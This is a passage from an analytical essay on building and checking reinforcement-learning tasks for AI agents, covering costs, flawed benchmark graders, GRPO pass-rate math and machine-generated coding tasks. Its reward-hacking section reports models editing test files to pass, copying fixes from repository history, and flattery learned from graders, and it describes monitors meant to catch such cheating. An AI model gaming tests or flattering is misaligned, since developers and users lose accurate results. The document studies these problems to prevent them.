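
Coding environments are becoming more elaborate, though. One founder told Barber and Denain that these environments increasingly include other tools engineers use, such as GitHub and a program for tracking assignments. In an example from Kourabi and Patel, the model receives a Slack message halfway through a task with a requested change to the feature. These additions make a coding environment more like an office one, but a builder can reuse one copy of Slack across thousands of repositories.

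Barber and Denain say a copy of a spreadsheet program can support hundreds of tasks, because a task writer can load new data and ask for something different. *Terminal Agents Suffice for Enterprise Automation* (2026) tests models with 330 tasks on ServiceNow, a platform companies use to manage internal requests, and 207 on the business-management program ERPNext. WebHarbor has 3,518 tasks for 153 sites, or about 23 each. Much of the difference in the number of tasks probably comes from what the software does. A restaurant site lets people book, change and cancel a table, and once a task writer has covered those actions, new tasks start to repeat earlier ones.

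Professional assignments require expert work before anyone writes a task. *APEX-Agents* (Vidgen, Mann and colleagues, 2026) describes how the vendor Mercor created 33 imaginary projects in banking, consulting and law. A team of professionals carried out each project over 5 to 10 days, taking roles such as partner and analyst, with one expert playing the customer. Each project had an average of 166 files, including the emails, spreadsheets and slides the team produced. Experts then wrote 8 to 20 tasks for each project, 480 in all. Every project used the same basic set of nine applications, including mail, chat and spreadsheets.

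Vidgen and colleagues don't give the size of the teams. If five people worked eight-hour days, each project would have taken 200 to 400 hours of work. With an average of 14.5 tasks per project, that is about 14 to 28 hours per task before any tasks were written.

### Spreading the cost of the software

In January 2026, Kourabi and Patel put the price of a simple website copy built by overseas developers at about $20,000. One of Barber and Denain's interviewees mentioned about $300,000 for a high-quality copy of a complex product like Slack. Both figures are rough, and the second comes from one person, but a large gap makes sense. A food-delivery site, for example, mainly shows menus and takes orders, while a good copy of Slack needs channels, threads, search and permissions that respond correctly in whatever order the model uses them.

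The cost of one task is then

software cost / number of tasks sharing it + cost of writing and checking the task

A $300,000 copy adds $1,000 to the cost of each task if 300 tasks share it, and $100 if 3,000 do. A $20,000 site with 23 tasks, the average per site in WebHarbor, adds about $870 to each, almost as much as the $300,000 copy with 300 tasks.

Sharing the environment among more tasks doesn't reduce the second part of the formula. Suppose that writing and checking one task takes six hours at Mercor's average contractor pay of $85 an hour, or $510 before the vendor's margin. Including the $300,000 copy, each task costs $1,510 if there are 300 tasks and $610 if there are 3,000. With 3,000 tasks, labor makes up about five sixths of the cost, so each task would cost only $100 less if the copy were free. The developer's total spending would also rise from about $450,000 to $1.8 million.

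Writing 3,000 worthwhile tasks for one program may be hard. The ServiceNow set contains only about a ninth as many, and tasks that differ only in a name or a date probably teach a model little. A builder can get more from an expensive copy of a program by combining it with others. Kourabi and Patel describe joining a Slack copy, a browser and a code editor to simulate a software job more realistically, which allows tasks that none of the three could support alone. When a model has mastered the existing tasks, a writer can also add harder ones for the same software.

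Coding agents are reducing the cost of the software itself. In *Safe and Scalable Web Agent Learning via Recreated Websites* (2026), GPT-5.2 rebuilt websites from screenshots and wrote the scripts that start and reset them. In *WebAnything* (2026), Xie, Cai and colleagues report a system that rebuilt 244 sites without manual work on individual sites. $20,000 may already be too much to pay human developers for a simple site. If so, writing and checking tasks will make up a growing share of the cost.

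### Careless copies

In WebHarbor's pilot study, 13 of the 26 website copies made by coding agents had visual defects, such as pictures that did not match their descriptions, and 14 had broken or shallow functions, such as buttons that did nothing. The agents often missed these faults, but people found them easily. For the full collection, human reviewers compared each copy with the real site, carried out every task from start to finish and sent faults back to the coding agents. An average site went through two or three rounds of review lasting one to two hours each, or two to six hours in total, which is a small expense compared with the price of a copy.

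A fault in an environment can waste a training run or teach the model the wrong behavior. If the "Submit" button in the expenses program doesn't work, all 16 rollouts fail, and the developer has paid for computing that taught the model nothing. It would be worse if the program displayed "Claim submitted" no matter what the model entered, and the grader checked only for that message. Training would then reward the model for skipping the receipts. A working copy can also be too easy. If a copy of a hotel site lists only the hotel the task asks for, the model can learn to take the first search result, which will fail on a real site with 200 hotels.

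Training on careful copies of websites can teach a model skills that carry over to real ones. The WebHarbor team used RL to train a small model, with about four billion weights, on 123 of its copies. The model completed 81.2% of tasks on 15 live websites that it had not trained on. A model that started from the same weights but trained on live websites completed 74.1%. On a second set of live tasks, the scores were 70.4% and 67.0%. These results come from one small model. The other model's developers published its scores themselves, and the live sites may have changed since. The team also didn't train a model on unreviewed copies, so we can't tell how much of the gain came from reviewing them.

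Even well-made copies may be of little use to a frontier developer if the tasks are too easy. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, passed between 83% and 96% of WebHarbor's test tasks, depending on the grader and on the software that connected it to the site. Developers with models this strong need harder tasks, and many look for them in the professions.

### How OpenAI made GDPval

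OpenAI built the GDPval benchmark from 1,320 tasks that professionals wrote based on their own work (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025). Kourabi and Patel report that developers hire the same sort of experts to create training tasks.

OpenAI began with nine sectors that each contributed more than 5% of American GDP. Within each sector, it chose the occupations with the highest total earnings that consisted mainly of digital work. It used GPT-4o to classify the activities listed for each occupation in a government database as digital or not. An occupation qualified if at least 60% of its activities were digital, weighted by factors such as importance and frequency. This produced 44 occupations, including lawyers, nurses and industrial engineers.

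Contributors needed at least four years of experience in the occupation and had 14 on average. They also needed a CV that showed promotion and management responsibility, and had to pass a video interview, a background check and a quiz after training. OpenAI accepted fewer than 10% of applicants. Each contributor wrote a request like those they had received at work, attached any files the task needed, and supplied the finished product, such as a slide deck or a spreadsheet. Tasks came with up to 38 reference files.

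A model screened each submission for problems such as missing files or work that was too simple, and contributors could ignore its advice. People then reviewed it in at least three stages:

1. A generalist checked that the task followed the project's rules.
2. Someone from the same occupation checked that it was typical of the job and that a colleague could complete it with the material provided.
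3. Another expert worked with the author on revisions until the task met OpenAI's standard.

Tasks went through an average of five human reviews, or about 6,600 for the whole set. OpenAI recruited most of the reviewers from its contributors. Its researchers first checked every task themselves, then trained the people who consistently wrote good tasks as reviewers, and later promoted the best to lead reviewers. If good supervisors are scarcer than experts, as Barber and Denain's interviewees suggest, this is one way to train more of them, but it takes researchers' time at the start and moves the best task writers away from writing tasks.

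The final set has 30 tasks for each occupation, of which OpenAI published five. Patwardhan and colleagues write that a task takes an expert seven hours on average, but their summary of the full set gives a mean of 8.6 hours, a median of 4 and a maximum of 605, or 15 working weeks. A few very long tasks pull up the mean, so the median gives a buyer a better idea of how long a typical task takes.

Each GDPval task comes with its own request and files. The tasks don't share an expensive program whose cost could be spread across them, so the thousandth task takes about as much expert time as the first.

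The original grading method would also be far too slow for RL. Experts compared each model's work with the human version without knowing which was which, and one comparison took more than an hour. OpenAI collected three outputs from each model for each of the 220 published tasks and had three experts grade each output, which took about 2,000 hours per model. At one hour per attempt, grading R1-Zero's 5.3 million attempts would take more than 2,600 people a year of full-time work.

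OpenAI therefore also built an automatic grader. It agreed with human experts 66% of the time, while the experts agreed with one another 71% of the time. These figures are close as much because experts often disagree as because the grader is good. To train on work like this, a developer needs more explicit criteria, which take additional expert time to write.

### What longer tasks add to the cost

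For BankerToolBench, the data vendor Handshake AI had investment bankers write 100 tasks of the kind junior bankers do, such as building the financial model for a company purchase. A banker needs five hours on average to complete one, and up to 21. Creating the tasks took 172 bankers more than 5,700 hours in total, or about 57 hours per finished task, which is more than eleven times the average time needed to complete one.

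For each task, one banker wrote the request, did the work, compared the result with an AI agent's attempt and drew up a rubric. A second, experienced banker reviewed everything, and the two revised the task until both were satisfied. Two more bankers then had to accept the task, and if either refused, it went back for revision. The 5,700 hours probably also include work on the many drafts that were left out of the final set.

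Long assignments also need long rubrics because they can go wrong in more places. Lau and colleagues found that different bankers noticed very different flaws in the same piece of work. Their rubrics average 150 criteria, ranging from the valuation method to whether a company's name matches in the spreadsheet and the slides. APEX-Agents tasks, which experts estimated would take about 1.8 hours each, average four criteria and usually require a short message rather than a set of files.

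Those 57 hours of work would cost about $4,800 at $85 an hour, or $11,400 at $200, the top rate reported for Mercor's contractors in November 2025. Both totals are far above the $200 to $2,000 that Barber and Denain's interviewees gave as the usual price of a task. Handshake had reason to take extra care because it was publishing these tasks under its own name, so a private order for training may get less review. But a buyer who pays $2,000 for a five-hour banking task should ask which of these steps the vendor left out.

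Independent checking also takes more time when tasks are longer. Vidgen and colleagues had experts who had not worked on the tasks attempt 96 of the 480 tasks from scratch, and found minor problems in 10% of those 96. The attempts took an average of 1.37 hours each, or about 130 hours in total. Checking 96 five-hour banking tasks in the same way would take 480 hours.

Training on long tasks also uses more compute. The agents that Lau and colleagues tested called the underlying model up to 539 times for one banking task, so a group of 16 rollouts could need more than 8,600 calls. Kourabi and Patel add that harder tasks generally need more rollouts, because success is rarer.

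A long rubric makes up for some of this by giving partial credit. GPT-5.4, the strongest of the nine models that Lau and colleagues tested in spring 2026, satisfied every critical criterion on only 2% of tasks. If a model has a 2% chance of success on each attempt and the grader gives only a pass or a fail, all 16 rollouts fail about 72% of the time, and the model learns nothing from them. With 150 weighted criteria, one failed attempt can score higher than another, so the model can learn from the difference.

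## Checking that a task teaches what it should

When all 16 rollouts on a task fail, the task may be too hard for the model or it may be broken. The scores look the same either way, so the builder has to examine the task to find out which. Someone must be able to solve the task, the grader must pass correct work and fail wrong work, the model must not be able to cheat, and the difficulty must suit the model in training. It makes sense to check difficulty last, because a pass rate means little if the grader is wrong.

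### Whether the task is possible

The easiest check is to run the tests with and without the reference solution. As in SWE-rebench, they should fail on the old code and pass after the engineer's fix. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the developer Reflection AI, describes running this check on coding tasks, then repeating it with the software that submits and grades work during training. The repeat can catch faults in that software. In about 2.5% of the coding tasks inspected for *LEGO-RL* (2026), the grader applied the reference solution incorrectly, so even the right answer might have failed.

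A passing reference solution shows only that someone who already knew the answer could get the score. For example, an accountant who writes a tax task may rely on a fact she forgot to put in the client's file. A second expert can catch this by attempting the task with only the material the model will have, which the trade calls a blind solve. One founder told Barber and Denain that a task with a pass rate of zero may be infeasible unless another person has solved it blind.

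Some builders check tasks with a strong model, which is much cheaper than hiring experts. *Learning Generalizable Behaviors for Terminal Agents* (2026) used GPT-5.4 to judge 14,399 environments for command-line work against a rubric, then kept only those that a capable agent could solve, which left about 3,500. That last filter also discards sound tasks that people can do and the agent can't, and a frontier developer may want those most.

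### Correct work that fails

Builders often base a grader on one person's solution, so it can require details that only that solution contains. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives an example from SWE-bench Verified, a widely used benchmark of 500 software repairs. The task is to make a diagram tool show the types of variables. The tests load a function called `get_annotation`, which the description never mentions, so a model that solves the problem with a function of any other name fails. In another task, the tests cover three faults that the original engineer fixed at once, but the description covers only one of them.

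OpenAI had at least six engineers review each of 138 problems from the benchmark, and found that at least 59.4% had serious flaws in their tests or descriptions. In 35.5% of the 138, the tests required particular implementation details, and in 18.8% they checked for behaviour that the description left out. OpenAI chose these problems because its o3 model had not solved them consistently in 64 attempts, so the sample probably contains a higher share of flawed problems than the whole benchmark. The 82 or so flawed problems are about 16% of the benchmark's 500, so the overall rate is at least that high. Even 16% is a lot for a benchmark in which three experts had checked every problem before publication to remove faults like these.

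OpenAI then recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, but withdrew the recommendation in July 2026. In OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an automatic filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks. Researchers working with AI agents judged 200 tasks to be broken, and a separate group of engineers, five to a task, judged 249 to be broken. OpenAI's estimate of about 30% lies between the two. The engineers reviewed only flagged tasks, so the true number could be higher if the filter missed any broken ones. A separate audit of the whole set, in the LessWrong post *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, found 15% to 24% of tasks unsolvable, a narrower category that excludes tasks with tests that are too lenient.

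SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Pro are benchmarks, and a training set could be better or worse. *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) audited SWE-Gym, a public training set of GitHub repairs. Two models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, read every check in the tests and flagged those that a correct repair might fail. For each flagged check, coding agents wrote another repair that followed the description, then ran the tests on it. A task counted as flawed only if the tests rejected a repair that the models considered reasonable. By this standard, 55% of the 2,001 tasks the models judged were flawed. Two of the researchers reviewed 45 of the flagged checks without knowing the verdicts, and agreed that 33 demanded something a model could not have known. The true rate may therefore be somewhat lower, but it is still too high for a developer to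 ignore.

In a sample of 512 tasks, 74% of those that a small model never solved in eight attempts were flawed, compared with 20% of those it sometimes solved. Developers commonly drop tasks that the model never solves, which would have removed 40% of the flawed tasks. But the tasks removed this way did little harm, because a group of attempts at a task doesn't change the model's weights if they all fail. Flawed tasks that the model sometimes solved supplied about a fifth of the groups that did change its weights.

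One of these tasks is to make the pandas data library warn users that it will stop accepting a certain kind of input. The description doesn't give the wording of the warning, but the test requires the exact sentence that the library's programmers wrote. In one group of eight rollouts, every rollout added a warning, but only the two that reproduced the original sentence passed. Training then made the model more likely to repeat that sentence, which it could have produced only from memory or by a lucky guess. OpenAI found that every frontier model it tested could reproduce from memory the original repair, or exact wording from the description, for some SWE-bench Verified tasks.

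To measure the damage, Zhang and colleagues used RL to train a model with nine billion weights on 512 original tasks, and separately on 512 audited tasks of similar difficulty. The model scored 2.4 points higher on SWE-bench Verified and 2.7 points higher on a revised SWE-bench Pro when trained on the audited tasks, averaged over three runs each. Training on the original tasks brought no improvement on SWE-bench Pro. Replacing the never-solved tasks in the original set with tasks that the model sometimes solved gave no gain like that from auditing. Scores from individual runs overlapped, however, and nobody has repeated the experiment with a frontier model.

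Some flawed tasks are easy to repair. One went from no passes to seven out of eight after the team added a sentence to its description. But only 184 of 588 attempted repairs passed a second audit.

### Wrong work that passes

A grader can also have the opposite fault and accept incomplete or harmful work. Suppose the calendar tests check only February 2024. A model could fix that month, break the dates in 2100, and still get full marks.

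Zhang and colleagues collected 1,854 different repairs that passed the tests on their audited tasks. At least 26% were wrong, counting only repairs that two models judged wrong and that a program could show had broken something that worked before. The models could not determine whether another 37% were correct. Wrong repairs were common at every level of difficulty, so a moderate pass rate is not evidence that the passing repairs are correct.

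Lenient tests are also harder for reviewers to notice than strict ones, because they don't produce failures that would draw attention. OpenAI's engineers thought inadequate coverage was the main problem in 9.4% of SWE-bench Pro tasks, while its agent-assisted review found it in 4.1%. To catch lenient tests, a builder has to think of wrong solutions that nobody has submitted yet, or ask a model to produce some, and see which pass.

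The usual remedy for tests that accept wrong solutions is to turn each of those solutions into a new test. Zhang and colleagues added 493 tests to 143 tasks this way, and the new tests caught about a quarter of the wrong repairs that had been passing. The model's training scores on those tasks fell by 13 points, but its results on the two benchmarks did not change detectably. Perhaps the wrong repairs that still passed were enough to keep the model's behavior the same. The benchmarks also accept some wrong repairs, so they could have missed a real improvement. Zhang and colleagues note that a project called Arctic-SWE reports gains from stricter tests, but only from single training runs. The case for stricter tests is therefore weaker than the case for removing tasks that reject correct work.

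### Reward hacking

A gap in the grader matters more in training than in an ordinary exam, because RL makes behaviour that exploits the gap more likely. An exploit that first appears by accident in one rollout can become the model's usual method. One interviewee told Barber and Denain that a high reward "must mean the task was actually solved, not hacked".

Patel and Kourabi describe an early case in which researchers wanted a robot arm to stack a red block on a blue one. They measured success by the height of the red block's bottom face. The arm learned to turn the red block upside down, which raised that face without any stacking. The measurement usually went with success, but flipping the block was an easier way to increase it.

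Language models have done the same with software tests. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet sometimes edited the test file to make every test pass instead of fixing the program. Patel and Kourabi report that Anthropic greatly reduced this behaviour in Claude 4 by improving its environments, clarifying reward signals, and monitoring for cheating.

A third route is to look up the answer instead of working it out. Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks models, dropped SWE-bench Pro after finding that some models had copied solutions from the projects' records of later changes, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*. Cursor, which makes a coding tool and its own competing model, reported that 63% of Claude Opus 4.8 Max's successes on the benchmark came from retrieving the fix from those records or the web (as cited in Hyrax, 2026). When Cursor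 closed off both, the score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%. Retrieval had accounted for about 55 points of the original score, but the score fell by only 14, so the model could evidently solve most of those tasks without help. RL with the same access would still have trained the model to look up answers, even for tasks it could solve.

Builders can close many of these routes before training starts. They can delete the later history, limit internet access, and run the tests in a separate copy of the environment that the model can't edit. They should also remove impossible tasks, because a model can earn a reward on those only by cheating.

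Developers can't predict every trick, so they also watch for new ones during training. For software and command-line tasks, Reflection had a judging model examine every rollout that passed the tests. If the judge found cheating, the rollout got the same score as a failure of the same length. Reflection updated the judge's rubric as the model discovered new tricks, and removed some tasks altogether. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report*, the judge saw only the final code, so it could catch an answer written directly into it but would probably miss a fix copied from the web. Reflection also monitored the model's written reasoning for signs of cheating. It did not penalise the model for that reasoning, presumably because a penalty could teach the model to leave out any plans to cheat.

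One founder told Barber and Denain that a grader needs "many many iterations" of checking against reward hacking. Their interviewees still rank reward hacking as the top problem, although models have become less prone to it.

### Matching the difficulty to the model

Once the grader is sound, the pass rate becomes informative. The group comparison that DeepSeek used for R1 is called Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), and the company introduced it in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). With a pass-or-fail grader, the advantage (score minus group mean, divided by standard deviation) depends only on the share *s* of the group that passes:

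advantage of a pass = √((1 − s) / s)

advantage of a failure = −√(s / (1 − s))

In a group of 64 with one success, *s* is 1/64. The success has an advantage of about +7.9, and each failure has an advantage of about −0.13.

Since a uniform group teaches nothing, a hard task is useful only when at least one rollout succeeds. If the model's pass rate is *p* and the group has *n* rollouts, the chance of at least one success is

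1 − (1 − p)^n

For an easy task, the risk is instead that every rollout passes. The table gives the chance that a group contains both a pass and a failure.

| Pass rate | 16 rollouts | 64 rollouts | 128 rollouts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 15% | 47% | 72% |
| 2% | 28% | 73% | 92% |
| 3% | 39% | 86% | 98% |
| 10% | 81% | Over 99% | Over 99% |
| 70% | Over 99% | Over 99% | Over 99% |
| 95% | 56% | 96% | Over 99% |

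Several of Barber and Denain's interviewees wanted a minimum pass rate of about 2% to 3%, or at least one success in 64 or 128 rollouts. The table shows why the minimum depends on group size. At a 2% pass rate, a group of 64 rollouts includes at least one success about three times in four, while a group of 16 usually includes none and gives the model nothing to learn from. A vendor that promises tasks with pass rates "above 2%" should therefore know how many rollouts its customer runs.

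A few trial attempts also give a poor estimate of a task's pass rate. A task with a 10% pass rate fails eight times in a row 43% of the time, so many tasks that look impossible after eight attempts are hard but solvable. Even 64 straight failures do not rule out a pass rate of 4.5%, which would produce such a run about one time in 20.

One interviewee suggested discarding a task when the model passes it about 70% of the time. The model can still learn from the task at that point, since a group of 16 attempts will almost always contain both passes and failures. But it can improve by only another 30 percentage points, and it might learn something new if the same rollouts were used on a harder task. The right cut-off depends on what other tasks the developer has available. *AgentOmnia* (2026) drew its training tasks from those with pass rates of up to 80%.

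Dividing by the standard deviation gives extra weight to very easy and very hard tasks, an effect that *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) calls a difficulty bias. According to *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026), the weight on a small improvement is 1/√(p(1 − p)), where p is the task's pass rate. The weight is 2 at a pass rate of 50% and about 7 at 2%. Some developers leave out the division to avoid this. For those who keep it, a false pass on a very hard task is especially harmful, because it may be the only success in the group and the model will learn a great deal from it.

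Developers can also filter groups during training. In *DAPO* (2025), researchers from ByteDance and Tsinghua University kept drawing new mathematics questions until every group in each update had mixed results. When they added this step, the last of several changes to their method, the model's AIME score rose from 42% to 50%. But the discarded rollouts still use computing time. *Reinforce-Ada* (2025) points out that the rule also favours tasks of medium difficulty, because very hard and very easy tasks tend to give uniform groups. This could limit how much the model improves at the edge of its abilities. To address this, the paper varies the number of attempts per task so that hard tasks can also give a signal.

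Tasks that a model always or never solves can make up most of a pool. *SWE-Master* (2026) ran each task in several public coding sets between 3 and 12 times, and the model got the same result every time on most of them. *LEGO-RL* kept only tasks that the model had solved one, two or three times in four attempts, which left 2,699 out of 21,681. Even so, with one of its agent programs, 45% of the groups of eight attempts either all succeeded or all failed in the first pass through the tasks. This rose to 51% by the last pass because the model had come to solve more tasks on every attempt. Four attempts were probably too few for the filter. A task with a 5% pass rate has a 19% chance of at least one success in four attempts, so quite a few tasks from a large pool of very hard ones will get through.

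A task's current pass rate doesn't reliably predict how long the task will stay useful, either. Of two tasks with the same rate, one may move into the useful range while the model soon passes the other every time. Ellison, Ruiz and colleagues (2026), in *Where Groups Split*, propose training briefly on a small part of the pool, measuring how the pass rates of all the tasks change, and using those changes to forecast which tasks will stay useful.

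For this reason a developer needs tasks of varying difficulty. One of Barber and Denain's interviewees described a mix of tasks with success rates of 0%, 5% and 30%. As the model improves on the easier tasks, those at 0% can become learnable. This works better if the tasks share skills, so that progress on one helps with the next. A builder therefore has a reason to keep some tasks that no model has solved, provided a person has solved them blind.

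### When a model does the grading

Most office work can't be checked by running a test, so a judging model grades it against a rubric. In Interconnects' *Interviewing Ross Taylor on the state of AI*, Taylor, a former Meta researcher who now runs a start-up, calls rubrics the driving force behind projects like Deep Research, OpenAI's tool for writing research reports. Patel and Kourabi say OpenAI also trained Deep Research on tasks with known answers.

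How often an automatic judge agrees with experts depends on what it is asked. OpenAI's automatic grader for GDPval compared whole pieces of work, which leaves room for taste, and it agreed with professionals almost as often as they agreed with one another. Zhang and colleagues asked models the narrower question of whether a test required something that the task description did not determine. A single reading by Claude matched the final verdict on 91% of tasks, and one by GPT on 95%. These rates are inflated because the models' own judgments went into the final verdicts. Still, the results suggest breaking a broad question such as "is this a good tax return?" into specific ones such as "does the return deduct the March payment?"

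Each criterion then needs checking, as a software test does. Before training, *AgentOmnia* used a model to remove criteria that were ambiguous, conflicting or incomplete, or that combined several requirements. For example, "The expense claim is accurate and neatly presented" combines two requirements, so two judges could reasonably give different scores to an accurate but untidy claim.

Small inconsistencies in a judge can have large effects under GRPO. Suppose that 16 answers are equally good, but the judge gives half of them 0.70 and half 0.71. GRPO divides each score's difference from the mean by the standard deviation. Both are 0.005 in size here, so the advantages are +1 and −1, the same as if half of the answers had passed a software test and half had failed. An exact grader would have given all 16 answers the same score, and the group would not have changed the model. The developer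 can reduce this problem by leaving out the division, averaging several scores from the judge, or ignoring groups with nearly equal scores.

Random errors in a judge's grades tend to cancel out over many tasks, but a consistent preference does not. If a judge slightly favours long or flattering answers, RL will make the model produce more of them, even though the judge's average agreement with experts may look respectable. Patel and Kourabi attribute GPT-4o's excessive flattery partly to RL on preference data from users, enough of whom liked being flattered. Developers should therefore measure a judge's agreement with experts again after training, using the trained model's answers.

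### Why hiring more people is not enough

Checking removes a large part of what builders produce.

| Pool | Tasks before | Tasks after | Share kept | Main requirement | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Gym repairs | 2,438 | 1,087 | 45% | Valid task, and tests that accept correct repairs | Zhang and colleagues |
| Command-line environments | 14,399 | About 3,500 | 24% | Passes a rubric, and a capable agent can solve it | *Learning Generalizable Behaviors for Terminal Agents* |
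| Coding tasks that already run reliably | 21,681 | 2,699 | 12% | Solved one to three times in four | *LEGO-RL* |

Software largely assembled these public sets, and a vendor that pays experts may do better. Reflection says the tasks it bought were high quality, though expensive. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report*, the company combined them with public tasks and its own machine-made ones, and cut the pool from several million to nearly one million. A developer that ordered 10,000 tasks and counted only deliveries would not know whether 9,000 of them were usable or 1,200.

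Hiring more writers increases the number of drafts but not the capacity to check them. Suppose that 100 accountants each write three tasks a week, and ten supervisors have 300 hours a week between them for review. If a proper review takes two hours, the supervisors can approve at most 150 of the 300 tasks. Hiring another 100 accountants would double the drafts to 600, but the supervisors could still approve at most 150. If they cut each review to half an hour, approvals could quadruple to 600, but more faults would get through. New writers also make more mistakes and need training, and both take up the same supervisors' time.

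One founder told Barber and Denain that maintaining quality while scaling is "the number one bottleneck that people see". Founders who sell quality control have an interest in saying so, but a researcher at one of the newer model companies, a buyer, also said the hard part was motivating contractors and checking their work.

Models can take over some of the review. OpenAI says agents now make it practical to find faults that people could not previously look for at scale. In the SWE-Gym audit, models wrote and judged everything, and two people checked 105 items. Model review works best for code, because a model can run a repair and show that the grader is wrong. A model checking whether a legal memo overlooked a relevant precedent may have the same gap in its knowledge as the model that wrote the memo.

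The remaining faults appear only during training. After each round of experiments, Reflection checked its rollouts for successes and failures caused by defects in the tasks, and its pool of tasks kept shrinking as a result. Vendors often don't know how their customers use what they sell, so they may never see these rollouts. Unless the developer tells the vendor about the defects it finds, the vendor's new writers will repeat the same mistakes.

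## Generating tasks by machine

Reviewers can approve only so many tasks a week, so developers look for ways to produce tasks with very little human work. They began with software repair, because running a program's tests can show whether a task works without anyone reading the task. They now also have models invent businesses, write rubrics and set problems for other models.

### Mining code history

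On GitHub, people report faults in posts called issues, and programmers propose repairs in pull requests, often with new tests. Badertdinov, Golubev and colleagues (2025), in *SWE-rebench*, explain how they turned about 450,000 Python pull requests into 21,336 tasks:

1. Simple filters removed pull requests that the project had not accepted, that came without tests, or that changed more than 15 files. About 153,400 remained.
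2. A model wrote up to three sets of installation instructions for each task and revised them when it saw error messages. It got at least one task running in 31% of the repositories.
3. Software ran the tests with and without the engineer's repair, and discarded tasks where the repair didn't work.

The overall yield was 4.7%. Installation and testing removed 86% of the tasks that had passed the filters, and better installers might save some of those. Badertdinov and colleagues also tried an agent that could run commands and see the results. It sometimes did better but used too much computing for a collection of this size.

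A task that survives all three steps can still have an unclear description or unfair tests. To catch such tasks, Badertdinov and colleagues trained a model on human judgments of SWE-bench tasks. On 413 examples not used in training, the model was right 79% of the time about whether a description was clear, but always giving the more common answer would have been right about 80% of the time. The model was right 67% of the time about whether the tests were fair, compared with 56% for always giving the more common answer. These labels are not accurate enough for a buyer to use in place of an audit.

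People did most of the work behind mined tasks years ago and for other reasons, when they noticed a fault, wrote the repair and tested it. This makes mined tasks cheap, but a developer can't order more of a particular kind. If it wants repairs to hospital billing software, it has to find such software with an accessible history.

Other developers have mined code on a larger scale. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), the technical report on a DeepSeek model, reports that the company started with millions of issues and pull requests in several programming languages and trained on 24,667 of the resulting tasks, a yield of roughly 1% at best. According to *GLM-5* (2026), the Chinese developer Z.ai gathered about 10 million pairs of issues and pull requests for a model to read in a stage of training before RL. For RL, where the code has to run, Z.ai reports just over 10,000 real software environments.

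### Planting bugs in working code

A builder can also add new bugs to a working program instead of looking for old ones. For *SWE-smith*, Yang, Lieret and colleagues (2025) had an agent install the current version of each of 128 Python projects and a person check the installation. They then created an average of about 390 tasks per project. Because all the tasks in a project share one installation, the builder doesn't need a separate installation for each task, which is the step that ruins many mined tasks.

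They made bugs in four ways. First, a model altered a function, either by adding an error on request or by rewriting the function from its name and description, which often introduced an error by accident. Second, a script made mechanical changes, such as removing a loop. In the calendar program, such a change might delete the rule for century years. Third, a model undid old pull requests. Fourth, software combined several bugs into one harder task.

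A bug became a task if it made at least one passing test fail. A model then wrote the bug report from the changed code, a failing test and the test's output.

| How the bug was made | Share that broke a test | Tasks | Cost per task kept | Score after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model adds an error on request | 56% | 17,887 | 0.7 cents | 5.7% |
| Model rewrites a function | 35% | 4,173 | 11 cents | 8.8% |
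| Program changes the code mechanically | 40% | 15,641 | Almost nothing | 8.6% |
| Model undoes an old pull request | 34% | 2,344 | 16 cents | 9.2% |
| Software combines bugs | 97% | 10,092 | Almost nothing | Not compared |

The cost column shows the cost of each attempt divided by the share of attempts that broke a test. To get the scores, Yang and colleagues had Claude 3.7 Sonnet solve tasks of each kind, trained a small model to imitate 507 of its successful solutions, and tested that model on SWE-bench Verified. The margins of error are 1.5 to 1.8 points, so the top three scores are effectively equal. Mechanical changes, which cost almost nothing, were about as useful as undoing real pull requests. Errors that a model added on request were the least useful, although they make up the largest group in the collection.

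The 50,137 tasks cost $1,360 in computing, or 2.7 cents each. That total includes bug reports for only about 10,000 of them. Writing reports for the rest at the reported 2.54 cents each would raise the cost to about 5 cents a task. The project also took about 20 hours of human work, which would add 3 cents a task at Mercor's average pay of $85 an hour. A finished task would therefore cost about 8 cents, compared with the $200 to $2,000 that Barber and Denain's interviewees gave for tasks on the market. The human work averaged 1.4 seconds a task, compared with 57 hours for each of Handshake's banking tasks.

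A model can improve substantially by imitating successful fixes to planted bugs. Yang and colleagues trained a model with 32 billion weights on 5,016 of Claude's successful trajectories, and its score on SWE-bench Verified rose from about 7% to 40.2%. They did not try RL. Some of the gain depended on Claude's ability, since a weaker teacher would have solved fewer tasks.

Studies disagree on whether planted bugs make worse training tasks than real ones. With about 500 trajectories each, a model trained on SWE-smith tasks scored 28.2%, compared with a published score of 20.6% for one trained on SWE-Gym's real repairs, but the two models used different agent programs. *Immersion in the GitHub Universe* (2026) compared the two collections under the same conditions and found SWE-smith slightly worse, even though it is much larger. The paper concludes that real data is inherently more effective,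 but it also introduces a new collection of real tasks. A slight difference between two collections is too little evidence for that conclusion, especially since the audit of SWE-Gym found that 55% of its tasks rejected reasonable repairs.

A planted bug may avoid some of those faults. Its tests usually call functions that already exist in the code, so the model doesn't have to guess the name of a new one. But the bug may be unlike any mistake a programmer would make. *SWE-at-Scale* (2026) addresses this by reversing real repairs, so that correct code becomes faulty, and training a model on the reversed pairs to plant bugs in other programs. In comparisons, bugs from its two versions were judged more likely to occur in real development 55.9% and 61.2% of the time. The improvement is fairly small, since 50% would mean no difference.

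Variety seems to matter more than realism or difficulty. Yang and colleagues trained models on 700 trajectories drawn from 4, 25, 50 or 100 projects, and scores rose with the number of projects. Harder tasks did not give consistently better results. Adding a project takes about eight minutes of human work, so a builder has little reason to generate thousands of bugs from a single one.

Kourabi and Patel think frontier developers probably mine the history of a private repository and then plant more bugs in the same code. Planting bugs still requires a good program and good tests, which people have to write first.

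### Writing the whole environment

Most office work has no repository full of tests, so a model has to create the setting as well as the task. DeepSeek-V3.2's training included about 85,000 agent tasks, but only a small share were entirely synthetic.

| Kind of task | Number | Environment | Instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Searching the web | 50,275 | Real | Written by models |
| Repairing software | 24,667 | Real | Taken from the internet |
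| Solving problems with code | 5,908 | Real | Taken from the internet |
| General work with tools | 4,417 | Written by models | Written by models |

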